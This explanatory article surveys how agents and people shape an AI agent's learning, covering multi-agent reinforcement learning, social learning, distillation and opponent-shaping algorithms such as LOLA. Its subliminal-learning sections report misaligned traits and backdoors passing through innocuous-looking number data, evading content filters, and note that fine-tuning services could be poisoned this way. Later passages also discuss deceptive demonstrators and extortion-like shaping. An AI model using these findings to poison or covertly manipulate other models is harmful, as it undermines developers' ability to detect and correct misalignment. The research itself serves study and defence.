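# How Other Agents and People Shape What an AI Agent Learns

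## An agent that learns while others act and respond

An AI agent is a system that observes its situation, chooses an action and then encounters the results. Some agents also learn, which means that those results change how they choose next time. An agent that works among other agents and people gets much of its experience from them. They influence what it learns by taking actions it has to respond to, giving it rewards, and writing the text it copies or reads. Researchers study this influence in multi-agent reinforcement learning (the study of several learners in one environment), learning from human feedback, and the younger field of opponent shaping, whose methods let one agent steer what another learns.

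An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a piece of text). When the model is used as an agent, those probabilities are its policy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a simple case in which the model replies with a single token, C or D, as its move in a game.

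A reward is a number that scores what happened. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to make the expected total of these numbers as large as possible, and one common way to do it is the policy-gradient update:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of expected reward

The gradient has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which expected reward would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The step size sets how far to move. An agent cannot look up its expected reward, so it has to estimate the gradient from play. It tries actions, records the return from each, and shifts its parameters to make high-return actions more probable; Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) give the general form in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. Many versions first subtract a baseline from the return, so that an action counts as good only if it did better than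 usual. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) play a group of games from the same random seed and use the average return of the other games as each game's baseline.

This formula has no term for other agents. Their actions affect it only through the expected reward, which the update treats as a property of the world. An agent that learns this way among other learners is a naive learner, which means it treats them as a fixed part of its environment.

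### Three stores of learning

An agent can keep what it learns in its weights, in a written memory outside the network, or in the text it is currently processing. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through series of professional tasks, covers the first two with a single update rule that takes in experience and produces new weights, a new persistent state, or both. If the developer freezes the weights, only the persistent state changes.

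A language model's context is the text in front of it: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of tool calls. In-context learning is adaptation to this text without changing the model's weights. It takes effect immediately but does not last. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of a million tokens for the company's current flagship models. Near the limit, the application asks the model for a summary and continues from that, possibly without some of the details. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that unsaved working context disappears when the window resets or the process stops. So whatever another party puts into the context affects only one conversation or task, unless something copies it into a longer-lived store.

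Such a copy is usually kept in written memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that the model can create, read, change and delete, and that persists between sessions. In a consumer chat product, a note normally affects only one person's account, but it can outlast the chat it came from. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a saved memory is stored separately from the chat that produced it, and deleting the chat does not automatically delete the memory. Notes in shared files reach further. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads instruction files throughout a codebase, so one line in such a file can affect every later session that works on the code.

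A weight update is a lasting change to the model's parameters through training, and it affects everyone who uses those parameters. This may not include all of a product's users, because developers can train an adapter, a small detachable set of extra weights, and load it only for some purposes. Both of the game experiments above train adapters. A single conversation can contribute to a weight update. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out, and that a thumbs up or down may send the entire conversation into training even if the user has opted out. Business customers are opted out by default. Anthropic excludes "incognito" chats from the data it uses to improve its models.

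A bad lesson is also easier to reverse in external memory than in the model's weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that whoever maintains an external memory can revise or version a single record, whereas an experience that training has spread across the weights is hard to locate and harder to delete. Repeated weight updates can also turn passing feedback, or the model's own errors, into lasting behaviour. But a record that is still stored in external memory can rank too low in the search results for the agent to retrieve it, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes retrieval returning more stale and low-quality entries as the sequence of tasks gets longer.

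Researchers disagree about whether keeping notes counts as learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that durable, general rules require a lasting change to weights or another learned policy, and observes that Reflexion, which its inventors call "verbal reinforcement learning", leaves the weights unchanged. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* instead proposes judging a memory by whether it improves later actions. The results so far are modest. The *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and supporting software, all with frozen weights, and the best passed 47.67% of the levels. Feedback after a failure, with one chance to revise, raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of a second try. The dispute matters less for the study of influence, because a false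 note that an agent consults next week will change what it does then, whether or not that counts as learning.

### How others get into the update

Other parties can influence what an agent learns by changing the situations it meets. The gradient is an average over the states the agent visits, which depend partly on what others do. An agent that negotiates only with partners who never bluff gets no experience of bluffs, so its updates won't prepare it for one.

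Other agents and people can influence what an agent learns through its rewards. Sometimes the influence is direct, as when a person rates an answer (often through a reward model, a second network that imitates the raters) or another agent rewards or penalizes the learner. Often it is indirect, because the reward for an action depends on what the others did at that moment.

A third way that people and other agents influence what a model learns is by producing text or actions that a developer trains it to reproduce. The update makes those outputs more probable regardless of reward, so whoever produced the examples directly sets the direction of learning.

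The text that an agent reads while it works also affects it, through the context, but doesn't change its weights unless someone later uses the record for training. One event can affect the agent in several of these ways. When a user writes an angry reply and clicks the thumbs-down button, the reply becomes part of the context for the next answer, the system may save a note about the user's preferences, and the company may train on the conversation.

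An influence's effect on what an agent does now is distinct from its effect on what the agent will do later. A request, a threat or a good argument can change an agent's next action without changing its policy, while a month of small punishments may change the policy thoroughly even if no single action shows the effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a course text, distinguishes static agents, whose training is over, from those that keep learning in deployment. It compares dealing with the second kind to training a puppy, because one has to consider what the other party will learn from each exchange as well as the immediate consequences. An agent that chooses its actions for their effect on another agent's later behavior is a shaper. Measuring a later effect requires removing the present influence and seeing what remains. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* does this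 for written memory by comparing an agent that keeps its accumulated state with a matched one whose state the experimenter has reset.

### Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma

The standard test of learning alongside others is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from Garcia Segura and colleagues, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair.

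| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. A player who defects scores 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so defecting always earns one more point. But if both defect, they score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

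Now let the agent cooperate with probability p and the other player with probability q. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities and simplifying gives the agent an expected reward of

1 + 3q − p

The agent controls only p, and the slope in p is −1 for any q. A policy-gradient learner therefore lowers its own rate of cooperation at every step. The other learner has the same sum with p and q swapped, so it also lowers its rate of cooperation.

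Suppose both learners start out cooperating 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 2.6 each, and each update lowers that rate by ten percentage points. If only one had updated, its first step would have raised its reward to 2.7. Because both update, each gets 2.4. At every step, a learner's own change raises its reward by 0.1 and the other's change lowers it by 0.3, and after eight steps both always defect and earn 1. (In a real network the steps shrink as the probability nears zero, but their direction stays the same.) Neither learner has made a mistake by its own standard, since each update improved its reward against the opponent it had just played.

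Both learners move towards defection because each has a selfish reward and updates independently. If each were rewarded with the sum of both payoffs, 2 + 2p + 2q, the same rule would push both towards cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained language models on summed rewards in a coin-splitting game. The models learned to cooperate, but then lost heavily to agents trained only on their own payoff.

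When the same two players meet many times, a policy can depend on earlier moves, so defection can be punished later. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over 20 rounds against it, constant cooperation earns 60 points and constant defection earns 4 + 19 = 23, so a naive learner with a fixed tit-for-tat partner has a strong incentive to learn cooperation. But a partner that is also a beginner does not yet play tit-for-tat. Early in training it does not reliably answer defection with defection, so a learner can gain the extra point from defecting with little risk of retaliation, and both learners defect before either has learned to reciprocate. Neither learner's update accounts for the fact that defecting now will teach the partner to defect.

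Experiments support this. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which were given the rules and the last pair of moves and updated their weights after every 20 rounds. Over five random seeds, both players ended at 1.00 per round, the payoff of mutual defection. Giving one of them a running count of all earlier moves in the episode did not change this result. Piche and colleagues found the same in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, after removing the game's name and relabelling the moves A and B so that the models could not simply reproduce text about it from their training data. Their payoffs began above that of mutual defection, presumably because earlier training had made the models cooperative, and then fell to that level.

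Piche and colleagues report no difference when the length of the game is random, which suggests that a known last round, where nobody can punish a defection, does not cause the collapse. They also trace the result to 1996, when Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites observed it in small networks, so it does not seem to be specific to language models. Both recent teams trained open models in two-player games, and neither tested the largest commercial models for the same collapse.

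When other agents are also learning, the reward for the same action can change. In the same example, defection is worth 1 + 3q, where q is the probability that the other agent cooperates. Its value falls by more than two thirds, from 3.4 to 1, if the other agent goes from cooperating 80% of the time to never cooperating, even though the agent's action and the rules stay the same. Du and colleagues describe the general problem, called non-stationarity, in which each agent's improvement changes what all the others experience. Standard guarantees that a learning method will settle on the best policy assume that the environment's response to a given action does not change over time. That assumption fails when other agents are learning, so old data can mislead. Du and colleagues also report a more hopeful argument that, under certain conditions, a growing population of learners pushes its members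 to explore strategies they would otherwise never have tried.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the drift changes how much a player gains by defecting, but defecting is always the better choice. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, the better choice flips as soon as the opponent starts to favour a side, and the scores of Garcia Segura and colleagues' two naive learners hovered around zero. In the game of chicken, each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and every run settled into one driver swerving and the other going straight. The player with extra information came out ahead in 80% of runs, which suggested that the information helped. But when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's two moves, that player swerved at a different rate at the outset, and the better-informed player lost every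 time.

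## Learning from what other agents do

An agent can learn a task by watching another agent that already knows how to do it, even if that agent isn't trying to teach. People and animals constantly learn this way, but reinforcement-learning agents mostly fail to. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained novices alongside skilled agents and found that novices using a standard learning method did not benefit from the skilled agents' presence.

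### Why watching an expert teaches nothing by default

Their explanation uses an imagined room where an agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and walk to a goal behind it. The agent earns a reward for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. There are plenty of keys, and the door closes behind whoever goes through, so an expert can help a novice only by showing that the door opens, which a novice moving at random would rarely discover.

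For a single episode, the policy-gradient update works out as

gradient estimate = sum over steps of (direction that makes the chosen action more probable × reward that came afterwards)

If the novice never reaches the goal, the reward is 0 at every step, so the whole sum is 0. The novice's parameters then don't change over the episode, even if the expert opened the door in full view. Ndousse and colleagues show that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, has a similar problem. After enough unrewarded episodes, all its estimates are close to 0, and 0 then also counts as the "correct" value for the unfamiliar sight of an open door.

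They repaired this by giving the network a second thing to learn, which doesn't depend on reward. Extra layers take the current observation and the agent's action and predict the next observation:

prediction loss = average over steps of |next observation − predicted next observation|

When a novice fails to predict that a door will open, the large error produces a gradient that also changes the layers its policy uses. The network therefore begins to represent open doors. It also begins to represent what other agents are about to do, since they are part of what the novice will see next. The loss has no term for imitating other agents. Prediction is only a partial fix, because the agent still needs some reward to learn which actions to prefer.

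Ndousse and colleagues tested the idea in Goal Cycle, a 13-by-13 grid with three goal tiles that an agent must visit repeatedly in a hidden order. The first tile always earns 1. After that, each correct tile earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.5. A guess between the two remaining tiles is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 on average, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to use what a guess reveals does best to stop after the first tile. Agents turn from red to blue as they collect rewards, and back to red when they incur a penalty, which helps novices see whom to follow.

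Every agent trained alone, even with the prediction loss, ended up stopping after one tile, for a maximum return of 1. Novices trained among experts without an added loss did the same. With both the experts and the prediction loss, most of the five runs ended with higher returns than the experts. They also beat agents trained by imitation learning, which had direct access to the experts' observations and actions. But some runs failed to learn the task at all.

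The successful novices beat the experts by letting them take the risks. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed once the order was clear. Waiting made sense only because exploring risked a penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty, agents did not learn to rely on others.

The social learners also followed experts in new environments. The researchers moved all the trained agents, with no further training, to a version with four goals (six possible orders instead of two) and to two larger environments where walls hid a single goal. Each environment had new experts. The social learners had learned to watch whichever experts were present, and they outscored both the agents trained alone and the imitation learners. They sometimes also outscored the experts they had originally learned from. The imitation learners, which had learned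 one group's behaviour, did worse than those original experts in all three environments.

The drawback was that an agent could come to depend on others. After about 500,000 episodes alongside other agents, one agent had become good at following, but when alone it did the task badly and did not explore. Switching its training to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts fixed this, and it then outperformed agents that had only trained alone, though those agents never got past the first tile. The experts had learned the task through a curriculum in which the penalty started low and rose gradually, so agents can also learn it without company.

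### Remembering after the expert has gone

In Goal Cycle, the agent could follow an expert, but it was unclear how much it would retain if the expert left halfway through. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, using a three-dimensional version of the game with hills and obstacles. They use "cultural transmission" to mean that an agent improves when it sees a demonstration and stays better after the demonstrator leaves, all within one episode. The agent's weights are frozen by then, so it has to keep what it saw in its working memory.

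They measured it by comparing the same agent's scores with the expert present throughout (full), present for the first half only (half), and absent throughout (solo).

transmission = ½ × (full − solo) / expert's score + ½ × (half − solo) / expert's score

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 and 10, which gives ½ + ¼ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers perfectly scores 20 both times, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0.

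The researchers found what transmission requires by removing one component at a time. The agent needed a memory, an expert to watch during training, and an added loss for predicting the expert's position, which made the network attend to the expert. When any one of these was missing, the agent scored 0 in worlds with five goals, where a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. The expert also had to disappear at random during training. When it was always present, the agent learned to follow it but had little reason to remember what it did. In complicated worlds, the agent also needed a curriculum that widened the range of tasks only as fast as it could keep up.

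The researchers tested recall by running ten trials of 900 steps each in the same world, with the expert present only in the first. An agent trained without the disappearing expert could not continue alone. The full version kept up a good score for several trials, although it had never trained on episodes longer than 1,800 steps. It could also learn from a human player, though the only one tested was a member of the team. Each circuit can be run in either direction for the same reward, so the researchers could check whether the agent's information came from the demonstrator. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown.

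In a simpler world with four goals, transmission rose to about 0.75, then approached 1, then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By then the agent was working out the order of the goals by experiment and no longer needed to follow the expert. Once it knew the order, it also completed the circuit more efficiently than the expert, a scripted bot that went through the centre of every goal although touching it was enough. Agents trained without an expert never learned to experiment this way. So an agent that ignores the expert and scores 0 on transmission may still have needed an expert to learn its skill.

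Bhoopchand and colleagues are careful not to overstate how widely the recipe applies. It assumes a visible expert and a first reward that is fairly easy to find, and nothing in the game is irreversible.

### Training on another model's output

Language models learn from each other more directly through distillation. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, often to get a cheaper model with similar abilities. Every token from the teacher provides a gradient for training the student, whether or not there is a reward.

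The developer can pass on the teacher's output in two forms. With hard labels, the student trains on text the teacher has written. With soft labels, it trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information. If the teacher gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%, a written answer shows the student only whichever word came up. One version of soft-label training lets the student write the text and uses the teacher to grade it, by minimizing at each position

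sum over tokens of student's probability × log (student's probability / teacher's probability)

This sum is 0 when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise.

Since 2025, many researchers have studied what else a student acquires along with the skill its developer wanted. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues started this line of research that year when they reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

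In their main experiment, the researchers gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to love owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and removed every answer that contained anything other than properly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter discarded 23–38% of the data. They then trained a second copy, the student, on the remaining answers and asked it for its favourite animal without giving it the instruction. Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* reports that the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

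The same method also passed on harmful tendencies from a misaligned teacher, which had acquired them in earlier training. Students trained on its numbers encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

From the start, the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, and it required training. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* notes that placing the teacher's output in a model's context did not transfer the trait. The signal therefore seems to work through the weight update and not through anything a model could read in the numbers.

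### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues argued mathematically that if the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did, then under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's output moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the argument.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its output on number prompts is a + b, and its tendency to name owls is b. Raising b by 0.1 produces a teacher whose output on number prompts is also 0.1 higher. A student with the original weights then trains to match the teacher on number prompts alone, which requires raising a + b by 0.1. Both weights affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.05. The student therefore gains half of the teacher's increase in preference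 for owls, even though its training data never mentioned them.

In a student from a different base model, the output on number prompts might be a − b. To raise this by 0.1, gradient descent raises a by 0.05 and lowers b by 0.05, which makes the student less likely to name owls. Training on the same numbers changes this model's weights differently.

In a large network, the argument proves only that a small enough step does not move the student away from the teacher. It does not establish how far the student moves or whether the change would be noticeable. It also covers only teachers whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions.

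Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations. Training on the teacher's output builds a similar vector into the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated data kept almost all of the trait from passing to the student, and cancelling the vector in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

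If this account is right, a trait should transfer only if adding its vector to a model can induce it. The researchers tested this by adding the vector for each of 16 animals directly to an untrained model and checking whether the model's stated favourite changed. It did not change for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and preferences for these four animals did not transfer through numbers either. Transfer between models should also be weak, because different models represent the same concept by different vectors.

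### How robust the effect is

Researchers have reproduced the effect in several open models, but not consistently. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher model in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, arguing that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a common way to train adapters. LoRA's rank sets how many extra weights the adapter has. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student trained with the standard system prompt of Qwen, a family of open models, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

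The finding about context remains a limitation, but the claim about LoRA has not held up well. In the forum post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026), Lawrence Feng points out that earlier studies used the same step size for adapters of every rank, although small adapters need larger steps. With the step size tuned, small adapters acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. Large adapters and full training also acquired it but needed far more data, up to a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times was less effective than going through 25,800 different ones twice. Feng describes the work as preliminary, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full training, in much smaller models.

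Tang and colleagues then tested whether the teacher and student have to share a starting point. They used Pythia and OLMo, open model families built for research, whose developers released versions that differ in only one or two respects. The teachers preferred a particular animal, and the students trained on filtered numbers that the teachers had generated. The researchers counted a run as transfer if the student was more likely to name the animal than every control student, whose teachers had no such preference.

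| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

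Every row had more such runs than chance would produce. Contrary to some earlier explanations, a shared starting point is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it makes a very large difference. The typical effect between unrelated models is small, though in one run with both factors different the probability rose by 61 points. Most of these models have only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

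Results from training on soft labels make the table less reassuring. When the students wrote ordinary text and trained on the teacher's probabilities, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Among the small Pythia models, sharing a base model did not consistently increase transfer. Part of this transfer is easier to explain than the result of the numbers experiment, because the teacher still gave animal names extra probability even where none appeared in the text. Removing those names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer, and eliminated almost all of it between two sizes of Pythia in the one direction reported.

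Soft labels may also carry more than preferences for animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of learned capabilities and of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Its main backdoor result used the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. The paper presents this as evidence that such transfer is possible, and does not claim it is common.

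### What copying gets wrong

The simplest problem is that the agent being watched may be bad at the task. When Ndousse and colleagues replaced their near-optimal experts with imperfect ones, the novices still did better than agents trained alone, but they learned less and outperformed the imperfect experts in only one run in five. These novices were still training, so they could learn from their own rewards not to follow an agent that misled them.

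An agent that has finished training lacks that protection. Bhoopchand and colleagues had their expert demonstrate a wrong route. The agent followed it, incurred the penalties, and kept taking the same route after the expert left. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it never had a reason to check whether the expert was right. The researchers suggest training with a mixture of good, noisy and differently motivated experts so that agents learn whom to copy and when to explore, but they did not test this.

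A demonstrator could exploit such trust on purpose. In *Deception in Social Learning*, which is mainly about agents that reward one another, Chelărescu (2021) warns that a learner can be led into policies that are against its own interest without realizing it. Chelărescu also notes that most research assumes groups of nearly identical agents. In Goal Cycle, experts lose nothing when a novice follows them, so they have no reason to mislead it, and the environment computes the colour that marks a successful agent, so no agent can fake it. Ndousse and colleagues leave open how a novice should judge experts when there is no such signal. An agent that could look successful without being so could mislead novices that had learned to trust the signal.

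Distillation gives the student no such defence. Its loss measures agreement with the teacher, so a student that reproduces the teacher's mistake scores better than one that avoids it. The developer has to do the checking instead, and subliminal learning makes two obvious checks unreliable.

The first is to inspect the data. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists of numbers that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger, chat-trained models found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, so the signal seems to depend on different features of the data in different models. A filter that looks for words or suspicious numbers would miss it either way. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* mentions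 an effective countermeasure, but it works only if the developer already knows which trait to look for. The same post warns that an attacker could use innocent-looking data to misalign a model through a company's fine-tuning service.

The second is to test the models. A teacher's visible bias is only a rough guide to what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues taught one set of teachers a preference through documents that stated it at the beginning, and another set through documents that stated it at the end. Both sets became about equally biased, but the first passed on much less of the bias. A weak result with one student also does not rule out a strong one with another, because some versions of a model were effective teachers but poor students. Even testing the finished student can miss a bias if the test looks only at written answers. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of answering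 "cat" rose steadily from the start, but for a thousand steps the model almost never gave that answer, because the sampling method discards unlikely tokens.

Testing only for the teacher's exact trait may also be too narrow. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to express related traits. Students can also pass traits on to other models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* studied chains in which each model trained on data from the one before. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations.

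## Steering a learner through one's own moves

Two naive learners end up defecting against each other because each updates without accounting for how its update will affect what the other learns. Opponent-shaping algorithms include that effect in the update. In the methods below, the shaper plays the same game as the learner and cannot pay or fine it, so the shaper can influence the learner only through its responses to the learner's moves.

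*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the original algorithm of this kind. LOLA has several weaknesses, and most later methods are attempts to fix them.

### Anticipating the learner's next step

Let θ1 stand for the shaper's parameters and θ2 for the learner's. The shaper's expected reward, V1, and the learner's, V2, each depend on both. A naive learner in the shaper's place would try to raise V1(θ1, θ2), its reward against the other player's current policy. LOLA tries to raise

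V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

where Δθ2 is the update that the learner is about to make. The shaper therefore prepares for a slightly later version of the learner, and allows for the fact that its own policy affects what that later version will be.

To predict Δθ2, LOLA assumes that the learner is naive and follows its own gradient:

Δθ2 = η × ∂V2/∂θ2

Here η is the learner's step size and ∂V2/∂θ2 is its gradient. If the step is small, the shaper's reward after it is approximately

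V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 × ∂V1/∂θ2

The shaper then needs the slope of this sum in θ1. Its present reward contributes the ordinary naive gradient. The predicted step contributes a new term, because changing θ1 changes Δθ2:

LOLA gradient = ∂V1/∂θ1 + η × ∂V1/∂θ2 × ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2

The shaper uses this in place of the ordinary gradient when it updates θ1.

In the new term, η is how quickly the learner responds. If η is zero, the other player isn't learning and LOLA is the same as naive learning. The factor ∂V1/∂θ2 is what the shaper stands to gain from a change in the learner. The mixed derivative, ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2, is the shaper's leverage, meaning how much a change in its policy alters the slope that the learner is climbing. (In a network with many parameters, the mixed derivative is a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each player.)

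### An example with reciprocity

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the shaper can't change the direction in which the learner learns. The learner's expected reward is 1 + 3p − q, where p is now the shaper's probability of cooperating and q is the learner's. The shaper can raise or lower this reward by changing p, but the slope in q is always −1, so LOLA learns to defect just as a naive learner does.

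As an illustration of what repetition changes, suppose the players meet for many rounds. If the learner cooperated in the last round, the shaper cooperates with probability r, and otherwise it defects. The learner cooperates with probability q in every round. Leaving aside the first round, the shaper cooperates in a fraction rq of rounds, and the average rewards are

V2 = 1 + 3rq − q = (3r − 1)q + 1

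V1 = 3q − rq + 1

A naive learner in the shaper's place would use only its own slope in r, which is −q. It loses a point each time it returns cooperation and gains nothing from doing so as long as q stays the same, so it would reduce r to zero.

LOLA also counts the effect on the learner. The learner's slope in q is 3r − 1, so raising r by one unit raises that slope by 3, which is the mixed derivative. Each unit of q is worth 3 − r to the shaper. The LOLA gradient on r is therefore

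−q + 3η(3 − r)

With q = 0.5, r = 0.2 and η = 0.1, this comes to −0.5 + 0.84 = +0.34, so the shaper starts to return cooperation more often. (Foerster and colleagues simplified the rule by ignoring the fact that r also changes what the learner's cooperation is worth to the shaper. Including that effect would give +0.38.)

At first the learner keeps reducing its cooperation, because its slope at r = 0.2 is −0.4. Cooperation benefits the learner once r exceeds 1/3. If both players use a step size of 0.1, r passes 1/3 on the fourth update. By then q has fallen to about 0.40, and it rises from the fifth update on.

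The outcome depends on how fast the learner learns. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the gradient at the starting point would be −0.08, and the shaper would begin by returning cooperation less often. A shaper that misjudges the learner's speed can therefore start in the wrong direction.

LOLA doesn't make the shaper generous, either. If the learner always cooperates, r is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the shaper's gradient is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so the shaper starts to return less. Both players' gradients reach zero at r = 1/3 and q = 0.8. There the shaper earns about 3.1 per round and the learner earns 1, which is what the learner would get by never cooperating. This borders on extortion, in which the shaper makes cooperation only slightly better for the learner than not cooperating and keeps most of the gain.

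### LOLA in practice

Foerster and colleagues used a richer version of the repeated game, in which each player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When LOLA faced a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners would have, but LOLA gained more, scoring −1.28 to the learner's −1.54.

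In those runs, the agents had exact formulas for the rewards and their derivatives. When they had to estimate the derivatives from sampled play, the average reward for LOLA pairs fell to −1.17.

The largest test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate the other's parameters from its moves.

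### What LOLA has to assume

That drop reflects LOLA's need to know the learner's reward, parameters and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues could replace the true parameters with an estimate by finding the policy that made the observed moves most probable. But many sets of network weights produce the same behaviour, so the shaper cannot tell from the moves which set the learner has. Even with an estimate, the shaper still has to know what the learner is rewarded for and assume that the learner follows the gradient.

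The mixed derivative is hard to estimate from play because the estimates vary widely between games. For each game, the estimator multiplies the learner's rewards by two sums, one built from the shaper's moves and one from the learner's. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) attributes unstable learning to such estimates.

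LOLA also accounts for only the learner's next update, although a learner may go through hundreds. It therefore can't credit a move that lowers the shaper's reward now but raises it after the fiftieth update.

Finally, LOLA becomes inconsistent when both players use it, because each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return. Lu and colleagues show the danger in a game of chicken where each driver loses 100 points in a crash. Against a naive learner, LOLA quickly commits to driving straight, the learner swerves, and LOLA averages 0.94 out of a possible 1. When two LOLA agents play each other, both drive straight and average −85.96.

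The shaper could instead model the other player as a LOLA agent, but the other player could do the same, and so on without end. When Foerster and colleagues tried one extra level in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent with the extra level scored −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents got in the same experiment.

Other researchers have fixed parts of the method. COLA learns update rules that are consistent with each other. *LOQA* (2024) describes SOS, which combines LOLA with a more stable related method and has strong guarantees that learning will converge. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces POLA, which makes the update depend on how the policy behaves rather than on how its parameters encode that behavior. All three still rely on simulating the learner's update.

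### Treating the learner's training as one long game

Lu and colleagues dispensed with the simulated update in a method called M-FOS. Their idea was to treat the learner's whole training as a second game, the meta-game, in which one turn is an entire episode of the original game. It works as follows:

1. The shaper meets a learner that has just started training.
2. The shaper chooses a complete policy for the next episode.
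3. The two play the episode, and the learner updates itself in its usual way.
4. The shaper looks at the result and chooses its policy for the episode after that.
5. After 100 such turns, an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts the shaper's way of choosing policies to raise its total reward over all 100 episodes. The shaper then meets a new learner.

In the meta-game, the learner's update is part of the environment's response to the shaper's turn. The shaper learns by practice which policies lead to which changes in the learner, so it doesn't need a formula for the update or any second derivatives. It can also accept a loss in an early episode to gain more later.

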